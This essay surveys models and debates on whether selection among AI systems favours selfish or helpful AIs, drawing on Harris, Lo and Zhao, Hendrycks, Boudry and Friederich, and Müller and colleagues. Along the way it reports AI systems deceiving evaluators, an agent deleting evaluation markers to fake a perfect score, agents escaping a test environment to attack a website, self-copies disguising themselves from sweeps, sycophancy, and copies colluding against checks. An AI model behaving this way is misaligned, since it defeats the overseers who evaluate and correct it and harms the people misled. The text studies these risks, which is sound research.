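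Biologists call the first outcome "survival of the flattest". Wilke and colleagues demonstrated it in Avida, a platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes how they bred pairs of programs from a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The programs adapted to the low rate were fitter when mutations were rare. When the two competed at different mutation rates, the less fit but sturdier program won at high rates. Researchers later extended the work to viruses that infect bacteria. The effect also appears in artificial neural networks that copy themselves with errors. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports that fatal mutations became less frequent as the population moved to designs that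 tolerated errors.

The name "survival of the flattest" is a little misleading. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that resistance to mutation is one component of fitness, alongside copying speed, so the flattest design wins because it is the fittest when errors are common.

For AI, this means that a lineage whose successors reliably turn out well can beat one that grows faster but often produces flawed successors. Preserving a goal therefore helps a lineage compete if systems that lose the goal grow more slowly. In the example above they grew faster, so the lineages that kept the goal gained no advantage from doing so.

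### Successors on a branching tree

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris expects none of this to hold when AI systems design their own successors, since a successor may have little in common with its parent. He therefore replaces the landscape with an infinite branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program with fixed probabilities of producing particular successors. Even an exact copy counts as a new point, because it appears later than the original.

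In Harris's model, people have no control over which successors a program designs. They decide how much computing power those successors receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness. They might base it on how well programs do assigned tasks, or on their own judgement after talking to the programs and testing their output. The model doesn't fit neatly into either the breeder scenario or the ecosystem scenario, because humans choose which programs to run from those that other programs have designed.

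Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, there is nothing better to select and fitness can fall to zero. Even a capable system might design a worse successor because, as Harris notes, a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards a much better design.

Because immediate fitness is a poor guide, Harris defines a *lineage exponent*, the long-run growth factor per cycle of a program's lineage. If the lineage starts with one unit of the program and has total size *Z*(*s*) after *s* cycles, its exponent is the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows.

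Suppose program A multiplies by 2 in its first cycle, but its descendants multiply by only 1.2 per cycle after that. Program B multiplies by 1.1 at first, and its descendants multiply by 1.3. A's lineage is larger for the first eight cycles, but B's is larger from the ninth on because its descendants multiply faster. Someone who funded programs based on their first-cycle results would have picked A.

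A lineage's growth within a cycle depends on the ordinary average of its members' fitness. Its growth across cycles depends on the geometric mean of those averages, because growth factors multiply. A lineage whose members average 2 and 1 in alternate cycles has an exponent of √2, about 1.41, and eventually loses to one that grows by a factor of 1.45 every cycle. Some lineages fluctuate in ever longer swings and never settle on a single exponent. Harris tracks the highest and lowest growth factors that these lineages keep returning to.

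Harris proves that a successor's exponent can never exceed its parent's, because everything that descends from the successor also descends from the parent. He also proves that a trait takes over if systems with it have a higher long-run growth factor than systems without it. Lineages with the designers' values have a growth factor of 1.5 under perfect copying and 1.485 with 1 percent loss. Both are below the 1.6 of lineages with other values, so the other values take over.

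In one of Harris's examples, the root program has a fitness of 1. Each program has two equally likely kinds of successor, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit, and the size of the step halves every generation. A lineage that has only stepped upwards has an exponent of 2. A single downward step in the first generation cuts the exponent to 1, and no later improvement can make up for it. In the long run, nearly all programs descend from the line that never took a downward step.

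### What if every system can keep a copy of itself?

Harris then looks for conditions under which fitness does rise. A weak one is that every program has at least some minimum probability, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness. This bound can be very low. If η is 10 percent and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the bound is 0.2, which would allow the population to shrink by four fifths each cycle. Average fitness can also keep rising and falling forever.

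The stronger condition is *η-locking*, which requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value and that nearly all programs end up with fitness close to it.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the highest reachable growth factor is 1.6, η is 1 percent, and we set a threshold at 1.59. An unlocked program above the threshold sends at least 1 percent of its successors into locked lines, so the unlocked remainder grows by at most 0.99 × 1.6 = 1.584. Programs at or below the threshold grow by at most 1.59. But some locked line grows by more than 1.59, because programs above that level are reachable and each can produce a locked copy. Locked lines above 1.59 therefore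 end up with nearly the whole population. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.59 and 1.6.

In this result, locked programs take over the whole population. A locked copy keeps whatever values the original had and passes them on forever, as advocates of goal preservation hope. But fitness determines which locked copies become common. Even if every system could preserve its values perfectly, Harris's theorem would predict a population with the values of the fastest-growing designs. Those values would include the designers' own only if some design that held them grew as fast as any other.

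The two conditions are demanding. A locked copy's fitness must never change, which rules out people changing how they allocate computing power. And if fitness has no upper limit, even locking can't ensure that most programs are fit. Harris constructs a case in which each generation contains one extraordinarily fit program whose successors are mostly useless. Average fitness then grows without limit, but if η is 1 percent, nearly 99 percent of the population can have zero fitness. It is not known whether average fitness in such cases might also keep dropping back to low levels.

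### Deception and catastrophe

High fitness benefits people only if the programs that get the most computing power are also the most useful. Harris calls a program's value to people its *utility* and allows it to vary among programs with the same fitness. If average utility at each level of fitness varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded, then under η-locking with bounded fitness, expected utility approaches the average for programs of the highest fitness. The population therefore ends up benefiting people if its fittest programs are useful on average, and harming them if those programs are harmful on average.

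The result fails if utility has no lower limit. Suppose an ordinary system does 1 unit of good, one system in a million is bad, and a bad one does a billion units of harm. The average is then a loss of about 999 units per system, even though almost all systems are good. If harm has a limit, the share of bad systems eventually becomes small enough for this not to matter, but if harm has no limit, no share is small enough. Harris notes that even a small chance of one catastrophic program can make expected utility infinitely negative.

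Harris also considers programs that can deceive their evaluators. Each program's fitness, or growth factor, is the sum of a capability component and a deception component, which are inherited independently. Suppose capability can contribute at most 1.4 and deception at most 0.2. Under η-locking, the population's fitness approaches 1.6, which requires the maximum of both components. A perfectly honest program has a fitness of at most 1.4, so it is outcompeted even if it is as capable as possible.

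The conclusion depends heavily on adding the two components. In this model, deception always earns extra computing power, never makes a program less capable, and never gets caught. If evaluators caught some deceivers and shut them down, deception could lower fitness. The theorem is better read as describing what follows if people reward deception than as evidence that they will.

Harris provisionally advises putting an upper limit on fitness and allocating computing power by objective, automated criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task. Programs would then gain nothing from fooling human judges. He accepts that they could still do well on the measure without doing what its makers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

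The model's AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another, and they can't adapt the design of their successors to what people or rivals are doing. Programs on a tree can't merge, whereas developers constantly combine code and ideas from several sources, so a value could spread without its original lineage growing. Nearly all the theorems concern the limit of infinitely many cycles, so they don't establish whether a takeover would take a decade or a million years.

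### How fast could it happen?

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of three ways a population can adjust when its environment changes. In *Darwinian* evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and better-adapted lineages outgrow the others. In *Lamarckian* evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In *agent-directed* evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, keep the best and learn from there. In the Price equation, Darwinian evolution uses only the selection term, and the other two add a transmission term that points towards what the environment rewards.

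Each individual in the model chooses one of two actions. In every generation one action succeeds for everybody and the other fails, and only individuals who chose the successful action have offspring. If an action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction *p* of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would die out the first time that action failed. If a fraction *f* choose it instead, the growth lost per generation is

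*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

which Lo and Zhao call *growth regret*. It is zero when *f* = *p*.

In Lo and Zhao's main illustration, *p* moves from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new environment, and the rest behave in the old way. The adapted lineage grows about 8 percent faster per generation. Learning closes 10 percent of the remaining gap in each generation, and a variant closes a random fraction of it, up to half. Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations and counted the generations the population needed to reduce its growth regret to 1 percent of the starting level. Darwinian evolution took about 145 generations, Lamarckian evolution took 22, and agent-directed evolution took 6.2 with one variant and 3.9 with ten.

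Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the adapted lineage starts rare. At these settings, each tenfold cut in its initial share adds roughly 28 generations. The model has no mutation, so adaptation never happens if no agent has the right behaviour at the start. Learners don't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread.

The ranking depends on how well the agents learn. When learning closes only 1 percent of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, slower than Darwinian evolution. Lo and Zhao prove that learning wins in the long run if it closes more than a threshold fraction of the gap per generation, about 7.8 percent in this example.

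More variants always speed up adaptation, but each adds less than the one before. An agent optimizing only for speed would generate as many as its hardware allowed, while one that also had to account for the resources they use would generate far fewer. At the same settings, if each variant uses 5 percent as many resources as a round of learning, five variants minimize total resource use. Competitive pressure could push developers towards larger numbers.

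These figures describe behaviour, which can change while an agent's values stay fixed, because the agent can learn better ways to pursue them. They still suggest a reason to care about goal preservation in a competitive world. Without it, learning and search could, within a few generations, shift agents' values towards whatever the environment rewards. If agents do preserve their values, the population's values can change only through selection between lineages, which can be very slow while the competing values are rare.

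Lo and Zhao also study evaluators that aim at the wrong target. The agents approach that target as fast as they would have approached the right one, and extra variants only get them there sooner, while their measured performance improves. Lo and Zhao give a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which coding agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect when an agent had made up its use of a tool. This is a problem for Harris's advice to rely on automated criteria, because the agent defeated an automated check.

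In the model, selection eventually corrects the evaluator's mistake, because a lineage with the best behaviour leaves more offspring however the evaluator scores it. But the correction is slowest when the evaluator's target is only slightly wrong. If the best behaviour is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55, the better lineage grows only about 0.5 percent faster per generation, and starting from one in 10,000 it would take roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. Lo and Zhao want people to check evaluations independently and to keep the power to reject changes, or to suspend self-improvement, when checking can't keep up. People would also need that power because selection eventually restores whichever behaviour leaves the most offspring, whether or not anyone wanted it.

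## Would competition favour self-interested AIs?

The Price equation and Harris's theorems apply to any trait that affects growth, so they aren't enough to predict which traits will spread among AI systems. Hendrycks argues that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may come to dominate the development of AI. He needs both premises, because the behaviour of wild animals would be a poor guide to AI if people kept firm control over which systems spread, and people would have no need to resist selection if it usually produced kindness.

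### Selfishness without a selfish motive

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the propagation of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and altruistic if it increases the propagation of others. Neither definition mentions motives, so an animal can behave selfishly without understanding genetics. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. Hendrycks cites an estimate that such killings cause a quarter of all cub deaths. A gene that made lions care for every cub would leave fewer copies of itself than a gene for killing other males' cubs.

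Hendrycks says that, on this definition, an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no intentions. The definition is so broad that his conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. Spreadsheet software also multiplied while clerks lost work, and few people consider it a threat. The worrying systems are the ones that deceive people, resist being switched off or gather power, and Hendrycks needs further reasons to expect those.

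His main reason is that looser rules leave an agent more options. An agent that may break the law whenever the profit exceeds the likely fine has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus some illegal ones. It may seldom use the extra options, but it gains something each time it does.

This assumes that the extra options carry little penalty for the agent. In the earlier example, Closer's copies grew by 30 percent per release and Candour's by 10 percent. If shops caught some Closer agents misleading customers and deleted them, Closer would lose its advantage once the deletions reached about 15 percent of its copies per release. Below that rate, Closer would still outgrow Candour despite the deletions. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on how often people catch misconduct and how much the agent gains from it.

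He also expects selection to favour systems that are hard to switch off. A system built into a company's daily operations is more likely to be running in ten years than one that is easy to deactivate. Banks still use decades-old COBOL programs for much the same reason, even though those programs have no desire to survive. Being useful to its owner helps an AI spread, but so does persuading its owner that it has done well when it hasn't.

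### How selection might come to dominate

Hendrycks expects people to hand over control to AIs gradually because it is profitable. A company first checks its AI's work closely. After months without a correction, it drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with vague ones, such as telling the AI to design a campaign based on past successes, and gives it a bank account and authority over staff. Competitors have to follow or fall behind. As AIs take over the development of new AIs, people have less influence over the next generation, and selfish systems can use the control they have to gain more.

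His historical evidence is the shift in how researchers build AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. DeepMind's AlphaZero later taught itself several games, and large language models acquired abilities their developers neither planned nor foresaw. Developers accepted learning systems they understood less well because those systems performed better.

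This is good evidence that developers will give up a safety property when keeping it reduces performance. It's weaker evidence that they lose control altogether, since a modern language model is much harder to inspect than Deep Blue but also much easier to instruct. Opacity also doesn't make a system selfish. Hendrycks acknowledges that unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could prevent the competitive struggle he describes.

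### Why cooperation might leave people out

Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and in some chains of bacteria about one cell in ten dies to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that they wouldn't protect people from AIs.

Reciprocity can lead animals and people to help others, either because the favour is likely to be returned or because helping earns a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks it could lead AIs to cooperate with people while the two are about equally capable. Once AIs are far more capable, they would gain little from us and would do better to trade with one another, just as people seldom cooperate with ravens.

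But people, unlike ravens, own the data centres that AIs run on. However clever an AI is, it has a reason to satisfy whoever pays for its electricity and can cut it off. People would lose this bargaining power if AIs acquired their own hardware or if the law stopped protecting the owners. So Hendrycks's reason for expecting reciprocity to fail applies only after people have already lost a good deal of control, and he has to show separately that this would happen.

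Kinship is less promising. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* measures how closely related they are. (Hendrycks reverses the inequality when he puts it into words, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) Between a person and an AI, *r* is close to zero, so kin selection wouldn't favour helping even if the person benefited greatly. Between exact copies of an AI, *r* is 1. A system that accepted being shut down whenever this let two copies of it run would leave more copies than one that refused. Kin selection could therefore make AIs help their own copies, which would be a problem for a company that used one copy to check another's work.

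Helping a person increases the number of helpful AIs only if the person responds by running more copies of the AI that helped. The person is then acting as a breeder, and kinship plays no part, though someone might argue that language models are our cultural relatives because they learn from human writing.

Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate over groups whose members cheat one another, so a firm whose staff and AIs work well together might outlast one where they don't. Hendrycks replies that when people no longer contribute anything, groups made up only of AIs will outcompete mixed groups. Competition between groups can also make them more vicious towards each other. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but attack other troops mercilessly.

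Finally, more intelligent AIs might reason their way to morality. Hendrycks points out that this would keep people safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and AIs choose to act on them. An AI convinced of utilitarianism, for instance, might conclude that it could create more pleasure by replacing people with machines. Even if each condition had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be only about one in three.

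### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen criticised Hendrycks in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) for putting the chance of doom above 80 percent on the basis of verbal arguments. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models and that, with so much at stake, someone should build one.

One reason competition may not favour self-interested AIs is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them. Users had already moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because they liked GPT-4 better. Cowen allowed that some people might want ruthless agents, but he doubted that many people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant.

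People can also give AIs contracts. Economists have long studied how a principal, such as an employer, can motivate an agent whose effort it cannot observe. A shop owner might let an AI sales agent keep all the profit above a fixed fee. If the agent doesn't mind risk, this gives it every reason to work as hard as the owner would like. If it does mind risk, the owner must bear some of the risk, and the agent will slack a little. Cowen added that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which is a form of selection.

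His point about pleasing people is the stronger of the two. A contract can align an agent with its employer without protecting anyone else. If Closer earns money by misleading customers, giving it all the profit will encourage it to mislead them more. An agent that can lose only what it owns also has little reason to avoid a rare disaster that would cost other people a thousand times that amount.

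Researchers have since built some of the models Cowen wanted, including several in which people reward the systems that help them. Harris's model of deception partly supports Cowen's complaint, because its result depends on assumptions that a verbal argument could have left unstated.

### Dogs, cats and Darwinian spaces

*The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, is the most developed philosophical reply to Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI, but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. When he shows that it applies to AI, he relies on Lewontin's minimal conditions, which a dog kennel satisfies as well as a jungle does. When he predicts selfishness, he relies on what happens in the wild, where no one chooses which animals will breed. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference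 between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it is crucial to which traits spread.

The framework comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, which he imagines as the axes of a "Darwinian space". One axis is how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, another is whether small changes in design bring small changes in fitness, and a third is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Wild animals that reproduce sexually are close to paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. An empire that grows at its neighbours' expense is a more marginal case, because it competes but doesn't clearly have offspring.

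Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is some way from a paradigm case of natural selection. Engineers make large changes on purpose, while variation in animals comes mostly from small accidents. Companies also borrow from one another, which blurs the lines of descent between systems. Above all, people choose which systems survive, and they do so with some foresight.

These differences don't all make selfishness less likely. Borrowing can spread a harmful technique between companies as easily as a good one. A large design change can introduce a serious fault in one step as well as remove one. Most of the reason to expect less selfishness is that people do the selecting.

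Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Breeders of many kinds of dog killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. The dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and left different numbers of puppies, so natural selection in Lewontin's sense took place, and it made them docile. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

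They also argue that AIs that redesigned themselves wouldn't be undergoing blind selection either, because they would be choosing their own changes. That may be so, but humans wouldn't be making those choices. Several such AIs could still compete for computing power, and the ones whose choices led to faster growth would become more common.

### Can a market domesticate anything?

Companies race to sell AI systems with no single plan guiding development, and the result may be something that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that two other technologies, air travel and nuclear power, became safer under competition. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, so a poor safety record costs them money. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and led to settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now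 among the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics once predicted that rival operators would cut corners on safety.

Air crashes are visible, investigators can usually find out why they happened, and many of the victims are the airline's own customers. Nuclear operators work under regulations so strict that some analysts blame them for holding back the industry. These histories show that competition can reward safety when customers or regulators can see and penalise the danger. They are less informative about harms that buyers don't notice or don't bear. For example, a shopper misled by a sales agent may never find out, and the shop that pays for the agent may profit.

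Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that general-purpose AI can go wrong in far more ways than a reactor can, so regulators may not be able to list the dangers in advance. Engineers understand the inner workings of AI systems much less well than those of a reactor. They don't think either difficulty makes selfishness likely, since many rounds of testing for many purposes would still shape the systems according to human wishes.

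### Breeders who see only behaviour

On opacity, they answer that people improved crops and livestock for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when breeders produced poisonous potatoes, but it didn't produce plants that sought power.

Unlike a potato, however, an AI that understands how its developers choose between candidates might behave differently during testing to hide whatever would count against it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is close to circular, because only an AI that was already selfish would have a reason to hide its selfishness. For deception to be a Darwinian process, they say, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

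The reply overstates what Hendrycks's argument requires. Some selfish variants must exist, but training can produce them by accident, and selection only has to spread them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate systems, of which 20 are selfish and 2 of those hide it. Testing removes the other 18, which cuts the selfish share from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. That is a large improvement, but the selfish systems that remain are the ones that can pass the test.

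If the two systems with hidden aims spread no faster than the others after release, they stay at about 0.2 percent. If hiding their aims lets them take shortcuts that honest systems don't, their share will rise, and repeating the same test won't stop it. This can happen without selfishness gradually increasing from one generation to the next. Boudry and Friederich might refuse to call a single sudden variant Darwinian, but they concede that the distinction would be small consolation in a catastrophe.

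### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels brought the dispute to PNAS with the article that introduced the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Their examples of breeding include genetic algorithms, a technique from the 1960s in which a program varies many candidate solutions to a problem and keeps those that score best on a measure people have chosen. Their examples of ecosystems include Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. People set no target in Tierra, and its programs evolved parasites, then parasites of those parasites.

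Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving from breeding towards an ecosystem, and they point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry correctly replies that people chose the coding tests that decide which of those agents reproduce. But one agent erased the markers that revealed its made-up tool use, so it scored well on people's measurement without meeting the standard behind that measurement.

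A deeper disagreement is about what breeders select for. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a press release about the article, reproduces a diagram of the problem. Farmers bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that did not weaken the farmers' control over the animals' reproduction. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control other species.

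Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But Boudry and Friederich had earlier pointed out that a chess program doesn't know what it is or how it was trained, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do. Better chess programs are therefore weak evidence about agents that know who is testing them and why. Boudry's stronger point is that cognitive ability doesn't by itself produce a desire to escape, so Müller and colleagues need a reason to expect the desire as well as the ability.

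Müller and colleagues also objected that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can download, modify and share an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its internal numbers. Even if the developer selects for docility, later users may select for whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters. Boudry replied that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Medieval farmers also developed crops without a central programme. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that AIs will all turn out selfish, since different people want different things.

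That is persuasive for most traits, because hospitals, games companies and armies want very different agents. But nearly all buyers also want agents that cost little and need little supervision, and Hendrycks's argument is about those shared preferences. If an agent that hides its mistakes seems to need less supervision, hospitals and armies could both favour it. Boudry blames human greed for any harm caused by agents bred for addictiveness, as with cigarettes. He may be right about the blame, but the harm would still occur.

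The two sides agree that it would be dangerous to let AIs copy themselves in the wild. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to stop them would select for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 unauthorised copies are running and a sweep finds all but the 100 that can disguise themselves. If the survivors double every week, there will be more than 10,000 again after seven weeks, and the same sweep will find hardly any of them. This resistance develops only if the survivors pass on the disguise, because if they survived by luck, a second sweep will do as well as the first.

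Boudry accepts this, and thinks it plausible that self-copying AIs will get loose at some point. He expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. This is limited comfort, because the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population without threatening the species. Parasites also depend on living hosts, whereas AIs would need people only for as long as people keep their computers and electricity running.

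In July PNAS published *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), a condensed version of Boudry's criticism, with a reply from Müller and colleagues. Müller and colleagues argued that useful systems tend to be harder to control, which makes it more dangerous that tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. AIs could also gain leverage over people by deceiving them, which could help the AIs acquire the ability to copy themselves. Since experts disagree about the danger and the worst outcomes include the collapse of society, Müller and colleagues want governments to apply the precautionary principle and act before the evidence is conclusive.

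Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, conceded that breeders of AI will probably see only outward behaviour, and that this carries some risk. He objected to the precautionary principle because it leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, left people breathing pollution from fossil fuels. But he allowed that catastrophic and irreversible risks might deserve special treatment, and endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

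His main argument was that evolved animals have lasting drives that serve their own survival, while programs have narrow targets that apply only during a task. A program would sit idle forever if nobody asked it for anything. When a language model appears to deceive, Boudry thinks it is imitating the deceptive people in its training text. Its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

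Hendrycks's definition of selfishness doesn't require an AI to want anything, so most of this doesn't affect his argument. The claim about propagation does, because selection can favour deception only if a deployed model's successes influence which models come next. They do have this influence, since developers collect users' ratings, use them in training and drop models that users dislike. A model that gets better ratings by misleading people is more likely to influence its successors, whether or not it cares about the outcome.

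### Selected to please

In Boudry's view, companies, regulators and customers all push AI towards obedience and helpfulness, so AIs are becoming the opposite of selfish. If anything, they have become too cautious and too eager to agree. Hendrycks also predicted sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. People who try to reward an AI for being right end up rewarding it for saying what they believe, so an AI that knows more than they do can gain by repeating their mistakes.

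An episode in April 2025 fits both accounts. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, absurdly flattering to users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that users in its trials had liked the new version, that some expert testers had felt something was off, and that it had given too much weight to users' ratings in training. Selection for pleasing people had produced a worse model, as Hendrycks would expect, and OpenAI then noticed and corrected it, as Boudry would expect of a breeder. The correction was quick partly because the flattery was so obvious, and milder flattery might have survived.

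A sycophantic AI is in some ways the opposite of a domineering one, because it spreads through people's approval and gains nothing by ignoring them. But approval can also make a system hard to switch off. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users attached to the old model protested that OpenAI restored it for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT the following February. Like COBOL, GPT-4o stayed in use longer without having to seek its own survival.

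Sycophancy could do more damage in an AI that supervises other AIs. If its manager rewards good news, a supervising agent may report favourably on every system it oversees, including a dangerous one. Boudry argues that deception lowers an AI's fitness because laboratories retrain models they catch deceiving people. He cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that companies are racing to improve alignment and that newer models score better on tests of it. Both points apply to deception that developers detect, and better test scores don't rule out hidden deception outside the tests.

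### Evidence that would move each side

Hendrycks and his critics agree that AI systems undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense. They disagree about whether selection by people will tend to produce selfish behaviour, and whether people will keep doing the selecting.

Evidence about the first dispute has to come from markets where buyers can't easily check what an agent does, since even Hendrycks would expect honest agents to do well where buyers can. If honest agents held their market share for years against equally capable agents with looser rules, he would have reason to doubt that weaker constraints win. Boudry has said that in a genuinely Darwinian case of deception, deceptive agents would outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would be heritable and give them an advantage in the environment where they actually compete. Laboratory contests between agents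 can test parts of this. A company could also look for this pattern in the lineage records needed to apply the Price equation, if it tracked how often each model misled people outside the tests.

The disagreement over cognitive ability should be easier to settle. Researchers could measure whether successive models accept shutdown and correction, especially in situations they don't recognise as tests. If models became more capable but remained just as easy to correct, Müller and colleagues would have to explain why selection for intelligence had not eroded control. If models steadily became harder to correct, that would count against Boudry's comparison with chess programs.

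To work out who does the selecting, Rana and Singh propose checking each deployment for five properties: whether agents can create new instances of themselves; whether changes to their instructions, memories or tools persist; whether they have a way to produce variants; whether any pressures favour some variants over others; and whether agents have access to outside systems such as cloud computers. Even with all five, a company could still be breeding its agents if people approved every copy. Without that approval, the deployment would be close to an ecosystem.

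A reader of Boudry's essay argued that the boundary had already collapsed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. A break-out isn't evolution in the wild unless the agents leave modified copies that go on to compete. But OpenAI had full control over which of these agents existed, and they still pursued a score in a way the company had not intended. That supports Müller and colleagues' claim that breeding can go wrong.

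The clearest sign of an ecosystem would be AI systems that run on computers without the owners' consent and pass on changes that make some spread faster than others.

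## When would competition favour AIs that help people?

In 1863 Samuel Butler guessed that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people. AI systems still depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a preprint, Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to work out when this dependence would lead competition to favour helpful systems. They find that it does so only if people single out the helpful systems and give them something the others don't get.

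### Benefits that every lineage shares

The model describes a population of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a system. A *self-directed* instance uses everything it earns to make more copies. An *aligned* instance gives up a fraction *c* of that growth to provide a service to people, such as public-health work. Both terms describe behaviour, so an aligned instance need not care about anyone.

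Suppose one lineage runs a service that detects disease outbreaks early. People become healthier and richer and build more data centres, which rent space to anybody. Self-directed lineages grow in the new data centres just as the helpful lineage does, but without spending resources on the service. The helpful lineage may end up with more copies than it would otherwise have had, but with a smaller share of the total. In the Price equation, a benefit that reaches every lineage equally, however large, adds nothing to selection, which leaves only the effect of the resources the helpful lineage spends.

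Helping can therefore survive only if people treat helpful instances better than the rest. Lo and Zhao suppose that people reward a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The difference between the two, *r* = 2*s* − 1, is the *targeting coefficient*. It is 0 if people hand out rewards at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. If a reward adds a fraction *B* to an instance's normal growth, a helpful instance earns *rB* more on average than a self-directed one. Selection favours helping all the time whenever

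*rB* ≥ *c*

If helping reduces an instance's growth by 10 percent and people judge correctly nine times in ten, *r* is 0.8 and the reward must be at least 12.5 percent of normal growth. The minimum rises to 20 percent if people are right three times in four, and to 100 percent if they are right only 55 percent of the time.

### The resemblance to Hamilton's rule

Lo and Zhao compare this condition with Hamilton's rule, the condition under which helping relatives spreads: *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness. W. D. Hamilton proposed the rule in 1964 (Allen, 2025, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*). Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping a sibling spreads only if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

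Relatedness matters because it makes the benefit more likely to reach another carrier of the same gene. The "greenbeard" mechanisms mentioned in *The inclusive fitness controversy* can have the same effect, because carriers of a gene recognise and help one another whether or not they are kin. In Lo and Zhao's model, people play this role by returning part of the benefit to systems that help, and the targeting coefficient measures how well they direct it to those systems.

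However, *b* in Hamilton's rule is the recipient's gain, while *B* in Lo and Zhao's condition is what people give back to the AI. So an AI that saves a thousand lives does no better than one that saves an hour of paperwork if people reward them equally.

Biologists still argue about how general Hamilton's rule is. Some think it almost never holds, while others think it is as general as natural selection (van Veelen, 2025, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*). Both sides accept the classical version when costs and benefits add up and don't depend on what others are doing. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that the rule made accurate predictions for evolving robots. The robots' artificial genes interacted in complicated ways, but the costs and benefits of helping still added up.

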